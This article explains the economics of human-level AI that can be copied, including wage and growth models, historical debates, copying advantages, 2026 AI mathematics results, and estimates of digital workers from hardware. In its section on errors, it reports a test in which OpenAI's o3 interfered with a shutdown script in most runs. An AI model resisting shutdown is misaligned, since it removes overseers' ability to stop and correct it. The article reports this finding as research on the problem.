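# The economics of human-level AI that can be copied at the cost of hardware

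## What human-level AI is and the economic ideas needed to study it

The economics of human-level AI is the study of what happens to output, wages and ownership once software can do the work of people. Its starting point is that AI workers can be copied, whereas each person takes about two decades to raise and train. Training an AI system is also long and expensive, but it produces a set of files, and whoever holds them can run copies of the system on any suitable hardware that is available. A thousand copies can work at the same time, and each additional copy costs only the hardware and electricity it runs on.

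Economists developed most of their ideas in a world where skilled people are scarce. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, describe a move from an economy limited by its supply of human intelligence to one where intelligence is abundant and easy to reproduce. Their paper introduces work from a September 2025 conference, for which contributors were asked to assume that such a technology exists and work out what follows. Much of the literature likewise assumes the technology and studies its consequences.

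### The recipe and the resource

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do all the economically valuable work that people do, given enough compute. Compute is the stock of computing hardware, or the number of calculations it can perform in a given time. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) treats AGI as a recipe, the knowledge of how to turn compute into any kind of work. If a society had the recipe but only enough hardware for a few thousand copies, most people would go on working much as before. The larger effects would come as chip factories and data centres grew.

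For each kind of work, Restrepo defines the amount of compute needed to match one unit of what a person does. AGI exists once that amount is finite for all work, though the compute may still be expensive. Suppose an AI therapist as good as the best human one uses compute that rents for $400 an hour, while a human therapist charges $150. AI can do the work, but hardly any patients would choose it at that price, while many would at $40 an hour.

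The definition is broad, and parts of it are open to dispute. It includes physical work, on the assumption that computers can control robots and other machinery (Restrepo then counts energy along with computation as the resource). It also includes work that seems to need a human touch. Restrepo argues that enough computation can make up for the lack of one. For example, few parents would keep a sick child from a superb AI doctor because it lacked a bedside manner. That seems right for medicine, but it is less convincing where customers are paying specifically for a person to do the job. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* allows for this case, giving the example of the status that comes from having a real human servant, which no amount of computation can supply.

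A digital worker is the amount of running AI that does as much work as one full-time person, on tasks the AI can do. This is a better measure of labor than the number of copies, because a copy may run faster or slower than a person and doesn't need sleep. A single fast copy might equal ten digital workers. The unit also avoids the problem of deciding what counts as one machine. The British statistician I. J. Good (1962) wrote that if machines communicate closely enough, whether there is one machine or several becomes a matter of definition.

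Brain emulation could also produce human-level software that can be copied at the cost of hardware. An emulation is a simulation of a particular human brain, detailed enough to do what that brain does. Hanson, who calls it an "upload", adds that a good android body would let it do physical work too. An emulation would inherit the abilities of one person, unlike a trained AI system, which isn't modeled on a particular individual. This difference hardly matters for wages and output because the owner of the file can copy either one, and Hanson's model covers both.

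Human-level AI does not require superintelligence, which is AI far beyond human ability. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes something between the two: "a country of geniuses in a data center". Agrawal and colleagues take this to mean millions of systems that match or exceed the brightest people in virtually all cognitive fields, each working 10 to 100 times faster than any human. These systems would be faster and more brilliant than human-level AI needs to be, but they might still fall short of it because the description leaves out manual work.

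### A small economy

Imagine an economy with 100 workers and 100 identical machines, growing grain. The machines are its capital, meaning produced goods that serve to produce more; factories, robots and chips are capital too. A production function is a formula that gives output for any quantities of the inputs. Take this one, where Y is tonnes of grain, K the number of machines and L the number of workers:

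Y = 3 × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

With 100 workers and 100 machines, output is 300 tonnes. One more worker would raise it to about 302. The extra two tonnes are the marginal product of labour, which sets the wage in a competitive market. As Trammell and Korinek explain in *Economic growth under transformative AI* (2020), if one firm pays a worker less than their marginal product, another firm gains by offering more. At two tonnes each, the 100 workers earn 200 tonnes, so the labour share (the fraction of income paid for work) is two thirds. One more machine would add about one tonne, and the machines' owners collect the remaining 100 tonnes. This is close to the historical split in developed countries, where Trammell and Korinek put capital's share at roughly one third.

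Returns to scale describe how output changes when all inputs grow by the same proportion. In this example, doubling the inputs to 200 workers and 200 machines doubles output to 600 tonnes, which economists call constant returns. Trammell and Korinek defend this assumption by imagining a second earth, with all its labour and capital, which would presumably double output. Land on the real earth is limited, so the assumption is safer for small expansions than for enormous ones.

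Capital accumulation increases the number of machines but not the number of workers, as people save part of the harvest and use it to build machines. If the number of machines rises from 100 to 800, output only doubles, to 600 tonnes. An extra machine then adds a quarter of a tonne, down from a whole tonne. The wage doubles to four tonnes because workers have become scarce relative to machines. Saving alone therefore cannot sustain growth, and standard growth theory attributes the long rise in living standards mainly to technology that makes each worker more effective.

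All of this depends on how well machines can stand in for people, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another and buyers then use 3% more of it relative to the other, the elasticity is 3. The grain formula has an elasticity of exactly 1. Two other economies also produce 300 tonnes from 100 workers and 100 machines. In one, every worker operates exactly one machine and each pair grows three tonnes. In the other, a worker grows two tonnes alone and a machine grows one tonne alone. The table shows how the economies' results differ once there are 800 machines and still 100 workers.

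| How machines relate to workers | Elasticity | Output (tonnes) | Wage (tonnes) | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pairs | 0 | 300 | 3 | 100% |
| The grain formula | 1 | 600 | 4 | 67% |
| Interchangeable | Infinite | 1,000 | 2 | 20% |

Interchangeable machines give by far the most grain. The wage stays at two tonnes throughout, while labour's share drops from two thirds to one fifth. For the wage to fall, something else, such as land, has to run short. Trammell and Korinek report that estimates from many times and places put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour well below 1, somewhere between the fixed pairs and the grain formula. But those estimates are weak evidence about human-level AI, because they come from machines that needed human operators and human-level AI can be the operator.

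Copying also changes which inputs people can build. If digital workers count towards L in the grain formula, as machine labour does in Hanson's model, savers can expand machines and workers together, so diminishing returns no longer stop capital accumulation.

Bottleneck tasks may be another obstacle. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires that work either to expand or to become ever more valuable. Energy production, logistics and science are probably examples. Hospitality and crafts may not be, since an economy could keep growing with a fixed supply of them. Restrepo suspects the same is true of academic economics.

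### Growth rates and what they mean

At a steady annual growth rate g, income doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. That is 35 years at 2% growth, about 5 years at 15%, and a little over two and a half years at 30%. Over 35 years, 2% growth doubles income, while 15% growth multiplies it about 133 times and 30% growth nearly 10,000 times.

The 2% figure roughly matches US history. An article in Engineering & Science (1988) put growth in US real income per person at almost 2% a year since the Civil War, enough to nearly double living standards each generation. Total output grew faster, by about 3.4% a year from 1870 to 1984, because the population was also growing. Forecasts of AI-driven growth may use either measure, and the two growth rates can differ by a percentage point or more.

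Growth is explosive, in the strict sense, if its rate keeps rising, so growth of 30 per cent a year for ever is fast but not explosive. Trammell and Korinek divide explosive growth into two types, which are easiest to see in doubling times. Under steady growth, every doubling takes equally long. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. This would happen if the first doubling took 8 years and each later one took half as long as the one before, because the whole infinite series would take only 16 years. In a "Type I" explosion, the growth rate also rises without limit, but output is finite on every date. This would happen if the doublings took 8 years, 8/2, 8/3, 8/4 and so on, because the sum of those times has no limit. Physics rules out infinite output, as Trammell and Korinek say, and also rules out eternal growth at any steady rate. The practical question is whether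 an economy could follow one of these curves for a while before land, energy or something else stopped it.

Some authors call growth of 30% a year explosive even if the rate never changes, so two papers that both predict "explosive growth" may be predicting different things. Much of the substantive disagreement is about diminishing returns to research, which means that each advance tends to need more research than the last. Strong diminishing returns can hold growth to a steady rate even when the research workforce is expanding rapidly. If diminishing returns are weak, each advance may generate enough resources to produce a larger one.

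### From Ricardo to Leontief

For two centuries, economists have argued about machines that replace workers. In 1821, in a chapter added to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, David Ricardo retracted his earlier view that labour-saving machinery benefits every class. He gave the example of a capitalist with £20,000 who spends £13,000 of it each year supporting workers. They produce £15,000 worth of food and necessaries, and he consumes £2,000 of that as profit. One year he has half the men build a machine instead. He ends the year as rich as before, with £7,500 of goods and a machine worth £7,500. But after he consumes his usual £2,000, only £5,500 of goods is left to support workers the next year, down from £13,000, and the men whom the other £7,500 employed become redundant.

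Ricardo did not want to discourage machinery. He thought that inventions come gradually, that cheaper goods would encourage saving and so create new employment, and that a country that refused machines would drive its capital abroad. He also assumed that "machinery cannot be worked without the assistance of men". *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery* (2019) recounts that McCulloch, a Scottish economist, was even more optimistic and argued in an 1821 article that expanding production would re-employ displaced workers. Ricardo replied in a letter, printed in *The Works and Correspondence of David Ricardo*, that dropped the assumption that machines need human help. If machinery could do all the work that labour does, he wrote, "there would be no demand for labour", and only people with capital, who could buy or hire a machine, could consume anything. McCulloch has been right so far, as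 Hanson observes that machines since Ricardo's day seem mostly to have complemented human labour, but Ricardo's letter was about machines that nobody had yet built.

By the middle of the twentieth century, some people expected to build human-level AI. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, forecast in a 1957 lecture that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future", as quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). Simon later predicted, wrongly, that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. *This week in The History of AI* traces this prediction to his 1960 book *The New Science of Management Decision*, while *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* dates it to 1965.

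Simon's economic forecasts were milder than his technological ones. He relied on comparative advantage, the principle that workers should do the work they are relatively best at, even if someone else is better at everything. In a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage the corporation, discussed at length in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois 2002), Simon expected people to keep their advantage in flexible problem-solving, in using their eyes and hands, and in walking over rough ground. According to a later passage on the Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Comparative Advantage* page, he concluded that people and machines can both be fully employed whatever their relative productivity. Even if he was right, people could still earn little, because comparative advantage determines who does which job but not how much it pays.

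In 1965 Good described an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. He had touched on the idea three years earlier, remarking wryly that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself by designing a much better one. The concept of superintelligence and the growth models in which AI does research both developed from this idea.

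In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, the Nobel laureate economist Wassily Leontief (1979) pointed out that Americans had long absorbed labour-saving technology by working fewer hours. The manufacturing week shrank from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, but the normal week was still 41.8 hours in 1977. He also warned against taking comfort from rising labour productivity. If the harvest stays constant while tractors replace farm horses, output per horse rises every year even as horses become useless. An employer cares about how the cost of a horse compares with the cost of a tractor.

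Leontief (1983) made the comparison harsher in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, a chapter reprinted by the website Fabius Maximus (2015). He wrote that smaller oat rations could have kept tractors from replacing horses for a time, and lower wages can do the same for workers facing computers, but only temporarily, because machines keep improving and horses and people need a minimum to live on. He added that retraining was no guarantee of work, since horses displaced from transport and farming did not necessarily have another productive use. In Ricardo's chapter, the horse was instead the cheap substitute for workers, fed with the food that had supported fifty farmhands.

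Leontief knew that the analogy between workers and horses fails because horses could not vote. He thought that if they could, Congress would have found the money to keep them at pasture. For people, he proposed shorter working hours and income from outside the labour market. Creative imagination seemed to him the one faculty that machines could not replace, and he thought that art, science and business leadership all depended on it. The modern definition of human-level AI includes those kinds of work.

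## Why AI that can be copied might outperform people across fields

AI workers could outperform people without being more intelligent. The owner of a trained system can pick the best version, run thousands of copies of it at once and pass on what one copy learns to all the others. No employer can do that with human staff. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) works out the consequences for brain emulations. *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (Bostrom, 2000) applies similar reasoning to AI in general, and *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) catalogues the advantages. *What fully automated firms will look like* (Patel, 2025) describes an imagined company in which AI copies do all the work and all the managing, though Patel was only 25% sure that the picture was roughly right.

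### The cost of one more worker

Bostrom observed that once the first AI exists, a second costs almost nothing apart from the hardware. Sotala contrasts this with raising a child to 18 in the United States, which cost $216,000 to $252,000 at the time, not counting professional training. A copy of a trained system has all the original's skills from the moment it starts.

Suppose a company spends $1 billion training an AI engineer, each copy does the work of one human engineer, and raising and educating a human engineer costs $500,000. Both figures are invented, but if they were right, the training cost per copy would fall below $500,000 once the company ran more than 2,000 copies.

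| Number of workers | AI training, total | AI training, per copy | Human training, total | Human training, per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1 billion | $1 million | $500 million | $500,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $1 billion | $1,000 | $500 billion | $500,000 |

With fewer than 2,000 workers, people are cheaper to train. With a million, training the AI costs one five-hundredth as much.

Running costs don't shrink this way. If hardware and power cost $20,000 a year for each copy, a million copies cost $20 billion a year to run, which is twenty times the training bill. For a large AI workforce, the price of compute matters far more than the price of training. Hanson similarly guessed in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that the first emulation would cost many billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy perhaps thousands or less.

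Human training also lasts longer. Spread over a 40-year career, $500,000 of training costs $12,500 a year. A company that had to train a new system every year to keep up with its rivals would need 80,000 copies at work to get its yearly training cost per copy that low. Hanson thought that AI labour might not be cheap even if copies were, because sellers might charge well above the cost of a copy to recoup their training costs, as software companies do.

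Spreading the cost also makes broad expertise affordable. If the company spends another $10 million teaching its engineer patent law, that adds $10 per copy across a million copies, whereas a human engineer would give up years of work to learn it. Patel therefore imagines workers with a PhD in every relevant field and a close knowledge of every system their company uses. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) predicts great value from combining fields, since no person has time to notice all the connections between them. Some specialisation would probably survive. Patel suspects that complex skills take up a lot of room in a model but facts take up very little. He remarks that Llama-7B, a small language model, already contains more knowledge about both particle physics and leaky drains than any non-expert has.

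### Selection, speed and shared lessons

Copying lets an employer fill every post with the best candidate. Hanson's IEEE Spectrum article describes training a few machines intensely and then copying the best trainees. Suppose that trainees' output follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20% of the average. The best of 100 trainees would typically produce about 50% more than the average, and the best of 10,000 about 77% more. Unlike a human hire, that trainee could be copied as many times as the firm can run it. Patel extends the idea to teams, so that copies of a small group that works well together could take on a thousand projects at once.

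Copying the top trainee into every post works only as well as the test used to choose it. If that trainee is best at passing the test but not at the job, every copy will share the weakness.

Speed is a separate advantage. Sotala calculates that a mind running 10% faster than its rivals gains more than a month every year. Bostrom expected much more, reasoning that if computer speeds kept doubling every two years, AI could think over a hundred times faster than people within fourteen years of matching them. But by the time Sotala wrote, hardware was improving more by doing many calculations side by side than by doing each one sooner. Amdahl's law, which Sotala cites, gives the speedup from n processors when a fraction f of the job can run in parallel:

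speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

If 90% of a job can run in parallel, 1,000 processors finish it about 9.9 times faster, and adding more can never make it more than 10 times faster. This limit matters more for research, where later steps wait on earlier ones, than for treating patients or answering customers, where a thousand copies can serve a thousand people. Hanson adds that very fast workers may not be worth the extra hardware while their colleagues and machinery still run at human speed.

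Copies could also share what they learn, though wrong lessons would spread as fast as right ones. When one surgeon masters a technique, every other surgeon still has to practise it. Sotala suggests that digital minds could package a skill as a module and give it to all the others. Patel compares this to Tesla's self-driving software, which learns from the records of millions of drivers. How well it would work depends on how cleanly skills can be separated and how easily engineers can modify a mind, and Sotala leaves both questions open. Catalini and colleagues note that today's models stay fixed after training and have to look up anything newer, but they expect models that keep learning to arrive soon.

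Sotala also lists stamina and cooperation as advantages. An emulation's owner could save it while it was rested and restore that state whenever it tired. Copies with identical goals could work together without shirking. Patel likewise expects the conflict of interest between a firm and its staff to disappear, but he expects a worse one between AI managers who know everything about the company and human shareholders who know almost nothing.

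### Errors that every copy makes

Suppose three human reviewers each miss one fault in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated. Together they will miss only one fault in a thousand. Three identical copies of an AI with the same error rate will still miss one in ten if they all overlook the same faults, and adding more copies won't help.

Real copies fall between these extremes, because the same model can respond differently from one run to the next. Catalini and colleagues cite a test in which Schlatter and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model mathematics problems in a setting with a shutdown script. o3 interfered with the script in 79 of 100 runs, but in only 7 of 100 when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

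Hanson thought in 1994 that a large family of copies might suffer from its lack of varied thinking in trades that depend on creativity. He also thought sameness could be an advantage in a trade like contract law, because standardised workers can build a shared reputation. A client who has used one copy knows what to expect from the next. Shared learning partly undermines this benefit, because a system's good record is weaker evidence of how it will perform after it has changed.

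An owner could also train several different AIs. Training ten different AI engineers at $1 billion each would cost $10,000 per copy across a million copies in total, still one fiftieth of the figure for a human engineer. This is probably the best way to reduce shared errors, but systems that learn from much the same text may still make many of the same mistakes.

### The cost of checking the work

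Once AI output is abundant, Catalini and colleagues argue, people's capacity to check it will be what limits growth. They compare two costs for each task:

cost to automate = complexity of the task / (compute × (public knowledge + private knowledge))

cost to verify = expert's wage × delay before the outcome is known / expert's experience

Ten times as much compute cuts the first cost by 90% and leaves the second unchanged. The delay runs from milliseconds, for an error in computer code, to years, for a venture capital investment. It counts as a cost even if the expert spends little time on the task, because the expert stays answerable for any mistake that has yet to come to light. Experience lets people judge sooner, but the wages of the most experienced may rise faster than their speed. Comparing the two costs sorts work into four zones:

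| | Affordable to check | Too costly to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Costly to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

In the runaway risk zone, a firm can profit from using AI without checking it, while other people bear part of the harm when it goes wrong. Catalini and colleagues also expect fewer people to be able to check AI's work well, because AI takes over the junior work through which people become experts. They warn against relying on AI to check AI, since a checker with the same blind spots as the AI it checks gives false confidence.

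The argument is strongest where results take years to appear, but part of it is true by definition. Their model counts any check that a machine can run against a known standard as ordinary work, so whatever remains under "verification" is bound to be hard to automate. It also applies the cost of checking to each task separately. But if a firm waits five years to learn whether one copy invested well, it has learned something about every identical copy, and it can spread the cost of that wait across them as it does the cost of training. This works less well if the market or the system has changed in the meantime.

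### Local knowledge and physical work

Hanson conceded that people learn most jobs mainly by watching and working with colleagues. A copied lawyer would arrive knowing the law but not which clients pay late or which judge dislikes long briefs. Firms can collect some of this knowledge. Catalini and colleagues describe experts who record their judgement while overseeing AI, which produces the data used to train their replacements. But rivals hold some of the knowledge a firm would need. Patel notes that General Motors could copy engineers as good as Tesla's and still lack the millions of hours of driving data behind Tesla's software.

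Copying also helps less with local knowledge. A million copies can use the same course in patent law, but perhaps only one will ever need to know the drains of a particular village. That copy's work alone would have to cover the cost of learning them, as a person's would.

Physical work raises a similar difficulty, because every copy that does it needs its own machine, which someone has to build and maintain however cheap the mind becomes. Bostrom was too quick to call this part of the problem "trivial" on the grounds that cameras, speakers and robotic arms already existed. Hanson was more cautious and expected the lack of an ordinary body to hold back early emulations. He thought they would first find work in trades that need little contact with the world, such as writing novels and doing mathematics.

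### Mathematics in 2026

AI most clearly exceeds experts in mathematics, which needs no body and little local knowledge, and where a computer can check a proof written in a suitable language. In early August 2026, Howlett reported a batch of 10 AI-generated results in *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, a model that the company began training on August 28 had by September 21 solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem, and more than 100 other long-standing problems.

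On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solve 63% of the problems and settle special cases of another 27%. One paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros in only a narrowing sliver of that region. Another paper settles whether any algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions, a question mathematicians had answered for whole numbers in 1970.

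The release also supports the argument about combining fields. It covers most broad areas of mathematics, far more than any one mathematician works in. The paper on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

The model fully solved roughly 6% of about 4,000 open problems, which human experts had not yet solved. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reported that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

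The average result took about as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of this compute at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, including them raises the cost to between $1,100 and $11,000 per problem with a result. That is still much less than a mathematician's annual salary, although it excludes the cost of training the model. The zeta function result came from a different procedure and probably cost far more.

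Computer checking can greatly reduce the work of verifying a proof. The proof about the zeta function runs to 199 pages, but OpenAI also supplied a version for Lean, a program that checks every step. To know what Lean has confirmed, a reader needs to study only the nine lines that state the theorem. According to Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026), OpenAI had provided Lean versions for the main results of 300 of the 719 papers that remained after it withdrew three because of a sign error. Another 14 papers needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in advanced mathematics. The proof about solutions in fractions relies on two other new papers in the release, so a mistake in either could affect it.

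AI is less impressive at explaining its work and crediting other people's. Some mathematicians described OpenAI's handling of the August batch as research misconduct, and in October the company promised better citations and clearer exposition. The results may also have modest economic value, at least at first. Leech and colleagues see no practical use for the zeta function result, because the algorithms it might improve are already fast.

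Few other fields make work as easy to check as mathematics does. An AI chemist might design a promising drug in three hours, but trials in patients would still take years, and a thousand copies of the chemist would only add to the number of drugs waiting for trials. Most work is harder to check than a formal proof but easier to check than a new drug, so tests on paid work are a better guide to how AI would do in most jobs than its results in mathematics.

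## How many AI workers the available hardware could run

The owner of a trained AI system can run only as many copies as the available hardware allows. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimated that OpenAI could run about 7 million digital workers on the chips it was using. That is more than three times the 2.1 million people who work for the world's largest employer. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

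### Seven million digital workers

The method divides the number of tokens OpenAI's models process in a day by the number a person processes in a working day. Tokens are the words and word fragments that language models read and write.

Epoch AI estimated how many tokens OpenAI processed a day in two ways, from its hardware and from its traffic. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024, for running models rather than training them. Those chips could do about 10^25 calculations a day. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, probably needed 100 to 600 billion calculations per token, which gives roughly 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day. As for traffic, ChatGPT probably sent 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, that is 16 trillion tokens, and customers who connect their own software to the model might add another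 quarter. Epoch AI's median estimate was 19 trillion tokens a day. Google reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or about 32 trillion a day, so Epoch AI's estimate is at least plausible.

The number of tokens that equals a person's day of work is harder to estimate. People think at about 380 words a minute, or some 240,000 tokens over eight hours, but using that figure assumes that one GPT-5 token achieves as much as one token of human thought. Epoch AI therefore also looked at software tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems and records how long the same tasks take people. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a programmer an hour, which scales to 800,000 to 8 million tokens for an eight-hour day.

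| Measure of a day's work | Tokens per worker | Digital workers from 19 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed | 240,000 | 80 million |
| Software tasks, fewest tokens | 800,000 | 24 million |
| Software tasks, most tokens | 8 million | 2.4 million |

Combining the two measures gives a median of 7 million AI workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The median is close to the middle of the range from the software tasks, which seems reasonable because those tests measure finished work. But they cover only one occupation. GPT-5 can translate a document with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking would take, so the same hardware would support more AI translators than AI programmers.

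Having the capacity to run 7 million digital workers doesn't mean that OpenAI could replace 7 million employees. Most jobs include some tasks that AI can't do at any price, so a digital worker could take over only part of them. OpenAI was also already using that capacity to answer ChatGPT's users, many of whom were not asking it to do a job. Epoch AI adds that 7 million workers would be too few to transform the world economy even if they could do everything, because the world's working population is hundreds of times larger.

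### Dividing by the brain

Other estimates start from the brain. If a human brain performs about 10^15 calculations a second, then dividing a company's compute by that number gives the number of brains' worth of hardware it has:

10^25 calculations a day / 86,400 seconds / 10^15 ≈ 116,000

The token method's 7 million digital workers is about 60 times the 116,000 brains. Epoch AI puts the gap at around 500 times, which doesn't follow from its own figures. Part of the gap comes from working hours, because the brains would run day and night while a digital worker is equivalent to a person working eight hours a day. The brains would therefore match about 350,000 people working eight-hour days, which reduces the gap to a factor of 20.

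The remaining gap comes from software. The brain method assumes that AI needs as much calculation as a brain to do the same work. On the token method's median, GPT-5 does a day's work with about a twentieth of the calculation that a brain would perform in eight hours. But GPT-5 does this only on tasks it is good at, while the brain is also seeing, moving and learning. Tasks that AI can't yet do may need far more compute, in which case the token method overstates how many fully human-level workers the same chips could run. The brain method can't resolve this, because nobody knows how many calculations a brain performs. The hardware could run 3.5 million workers if a brain performs 10^14 calculations a second, but only 35,000 if it performs 10^16.

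A third approach is to estimate how many copies of a model could run on the hardware that trained it. *Counting AGIs* quotes an estimate that the computers used to train GPT-4 could run roughly 300,000 copies, each producing ten words a second. Forecasts for later hardware are much higher. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that at the end of 2027 a leading company would use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. Together they would do as much thinking as 50 million people, though the forecast depends on large gains in efficiency before then.

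### The count at the end of 2026

OpenAI's hardware has grown a lot since the 2025 estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts its compute at the end of 2025 at 1.74 million H100-equivalents (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million). OpenAI used about half of its compute that year to run models for users. It planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple the 2025 figure. If its capacity also tripled and the share used to run models stayed at half, it would have about 2.6 million H100-equivalents for running models by the end of 2026. The table extends the 2025 calculation on those assumptions.

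| | 2025 estimate | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents running models | 480,000 | 2.6 million |
| Tokens a day at GPT-5's efficiency | 19 trillion | about 100 trillion |
| Digital workers at GPT-5's efficiency | 7 million | 38 million |
| Digital workers at ten times GPT-5's efficiency | | 380 million |

Counting chips by their peak speed may understate the growth. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips also have better memory and faster connections, which matter a lot when a model is working through a long task. Multiplying the original 7 million by 4.6 gives 32 million, close to the table's 38 million.

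The last row of the table allows for better software. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Multiplying this by the growth in hardware would count some progress twice, since cheaper chips account for part of the fall. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.35 times as much computation each year as the year before. Dividing 13 by 1.35 leaves a roughly tenfold gain from everything else, mostly software but possibly also thinner profit margins. The same paper had already estimated a tenfold yearly gain from older prices. A model cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and less than three years later a better and faster successor cost $0.04. Since the hardware for running models is also growing 2.5-fold a year, the paper concludes that the "AI population" could grow 25-fold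 a year.

That figure is for an AI of fixed ability, and the gain varies a great deal by task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier finding that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only 3.2-fold on a harder one. It also finds that the price of running the most advanced models rises between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because they are larger and reason for longer. Companies therefore use much of the progress to run better workers instead of more of them. At the end of 2026, a company could run a huge number of workers as good as GPT-5, but its customers mostly want better ones.

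*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) separately estimates how many agents could run on the best current models. Li and Bye projected how many chips manufacturers could build from the memory shipped between 2025 and 2027, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model like those behind the coding tools Claude Code and Codex. They estimated 33 to 171 million agents, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Since a week has 168 hours and a full-time job takes about 40, agents that never stop would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same chips could run 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, equivalent to 8 billion employees by the same measure.

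These figures measure hours rather than output, so they aren't counts of digital workers. An agent may finish in ten minutes what takes a person a day, or work all night and produce nothing useful. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

### What an hour of AI work costs

At GPT-5's price of $10 per million output tokens, a programming task that takes a person an hour cost $1 to $10. A software engineer would earn $50 to $100 for that hour. The comparison leaves out failed attempts and the time someone spends checking the result, but GPT-5 would still be cheaper with a good deal of both included.

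The hardware itself costs much less. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents drew 1.9 gigawatts, so the 480,000 in the 2025 estimate would need about half a gigawatt. If they ran 7 million digital workers, each worker would use 75 watts and cost about $2,800 to build and $70 a year to operate. If they ran only 400,000, the building cost would be about $50,000 per worker, still less than many companies pay an engineer for a year.

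Hardware that costs $2,800 works out to about $2 a day over four years, while a digital worker's tokens cost about $27 a day at GPT-5's list price. The difference has to cover training, research, idle chips and free users, as well as any profit. This gap is consistent with Hanson's warning that AI labour may cost far more than the copies do.

The best agents can be much more expensive. Li and Bye calculate that selling just 20% of the compute available through 2027 at current prices would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Combined with their estimates of the number of agents, that implies a price of $9 to $92 per hour for each agent. At the top of that range, an agent costs as much per hour as a well-paid engineer, so it has to work faster or better to be worth hiring.

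### Chips, memory, power and money

The world's stock of AI chips passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The five leading developers together used about 6 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, so about 10 million arrived that year. Since 2024, new capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year, Epoch AI reports, doubling every nine months. At that rate, manufacturers would add another 25 million in 2026, bringing the total to about 40 million. The total had earlier doubled every seven months, so growth may be slowing, though the latest figures could also reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

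In 2025, the main bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins this memory to the processor, rather than the processors themselves, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A chip has to read a large part of the model from memory to produce each token, and its memory also has to hold the text that each agent is working on. Once the memory is full, the chip can't run another agent, however fast it calculates.

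Memory became scarcer in 2026. Wccftech's *Agentic AI Pushes CPUs to Pack 400 GB of Memory* reports that manufacturers are rapidly expanding their plants but that the new capacity isn't operating yet, and that Samsung expects a worse shortage in 2027. Agents add to the demand for memory because the programs they use run on ordinary processors, which need memory too. Data centres used to have eight AI chips for each ordinary processor and now have four, and the ratio may approach one to one.

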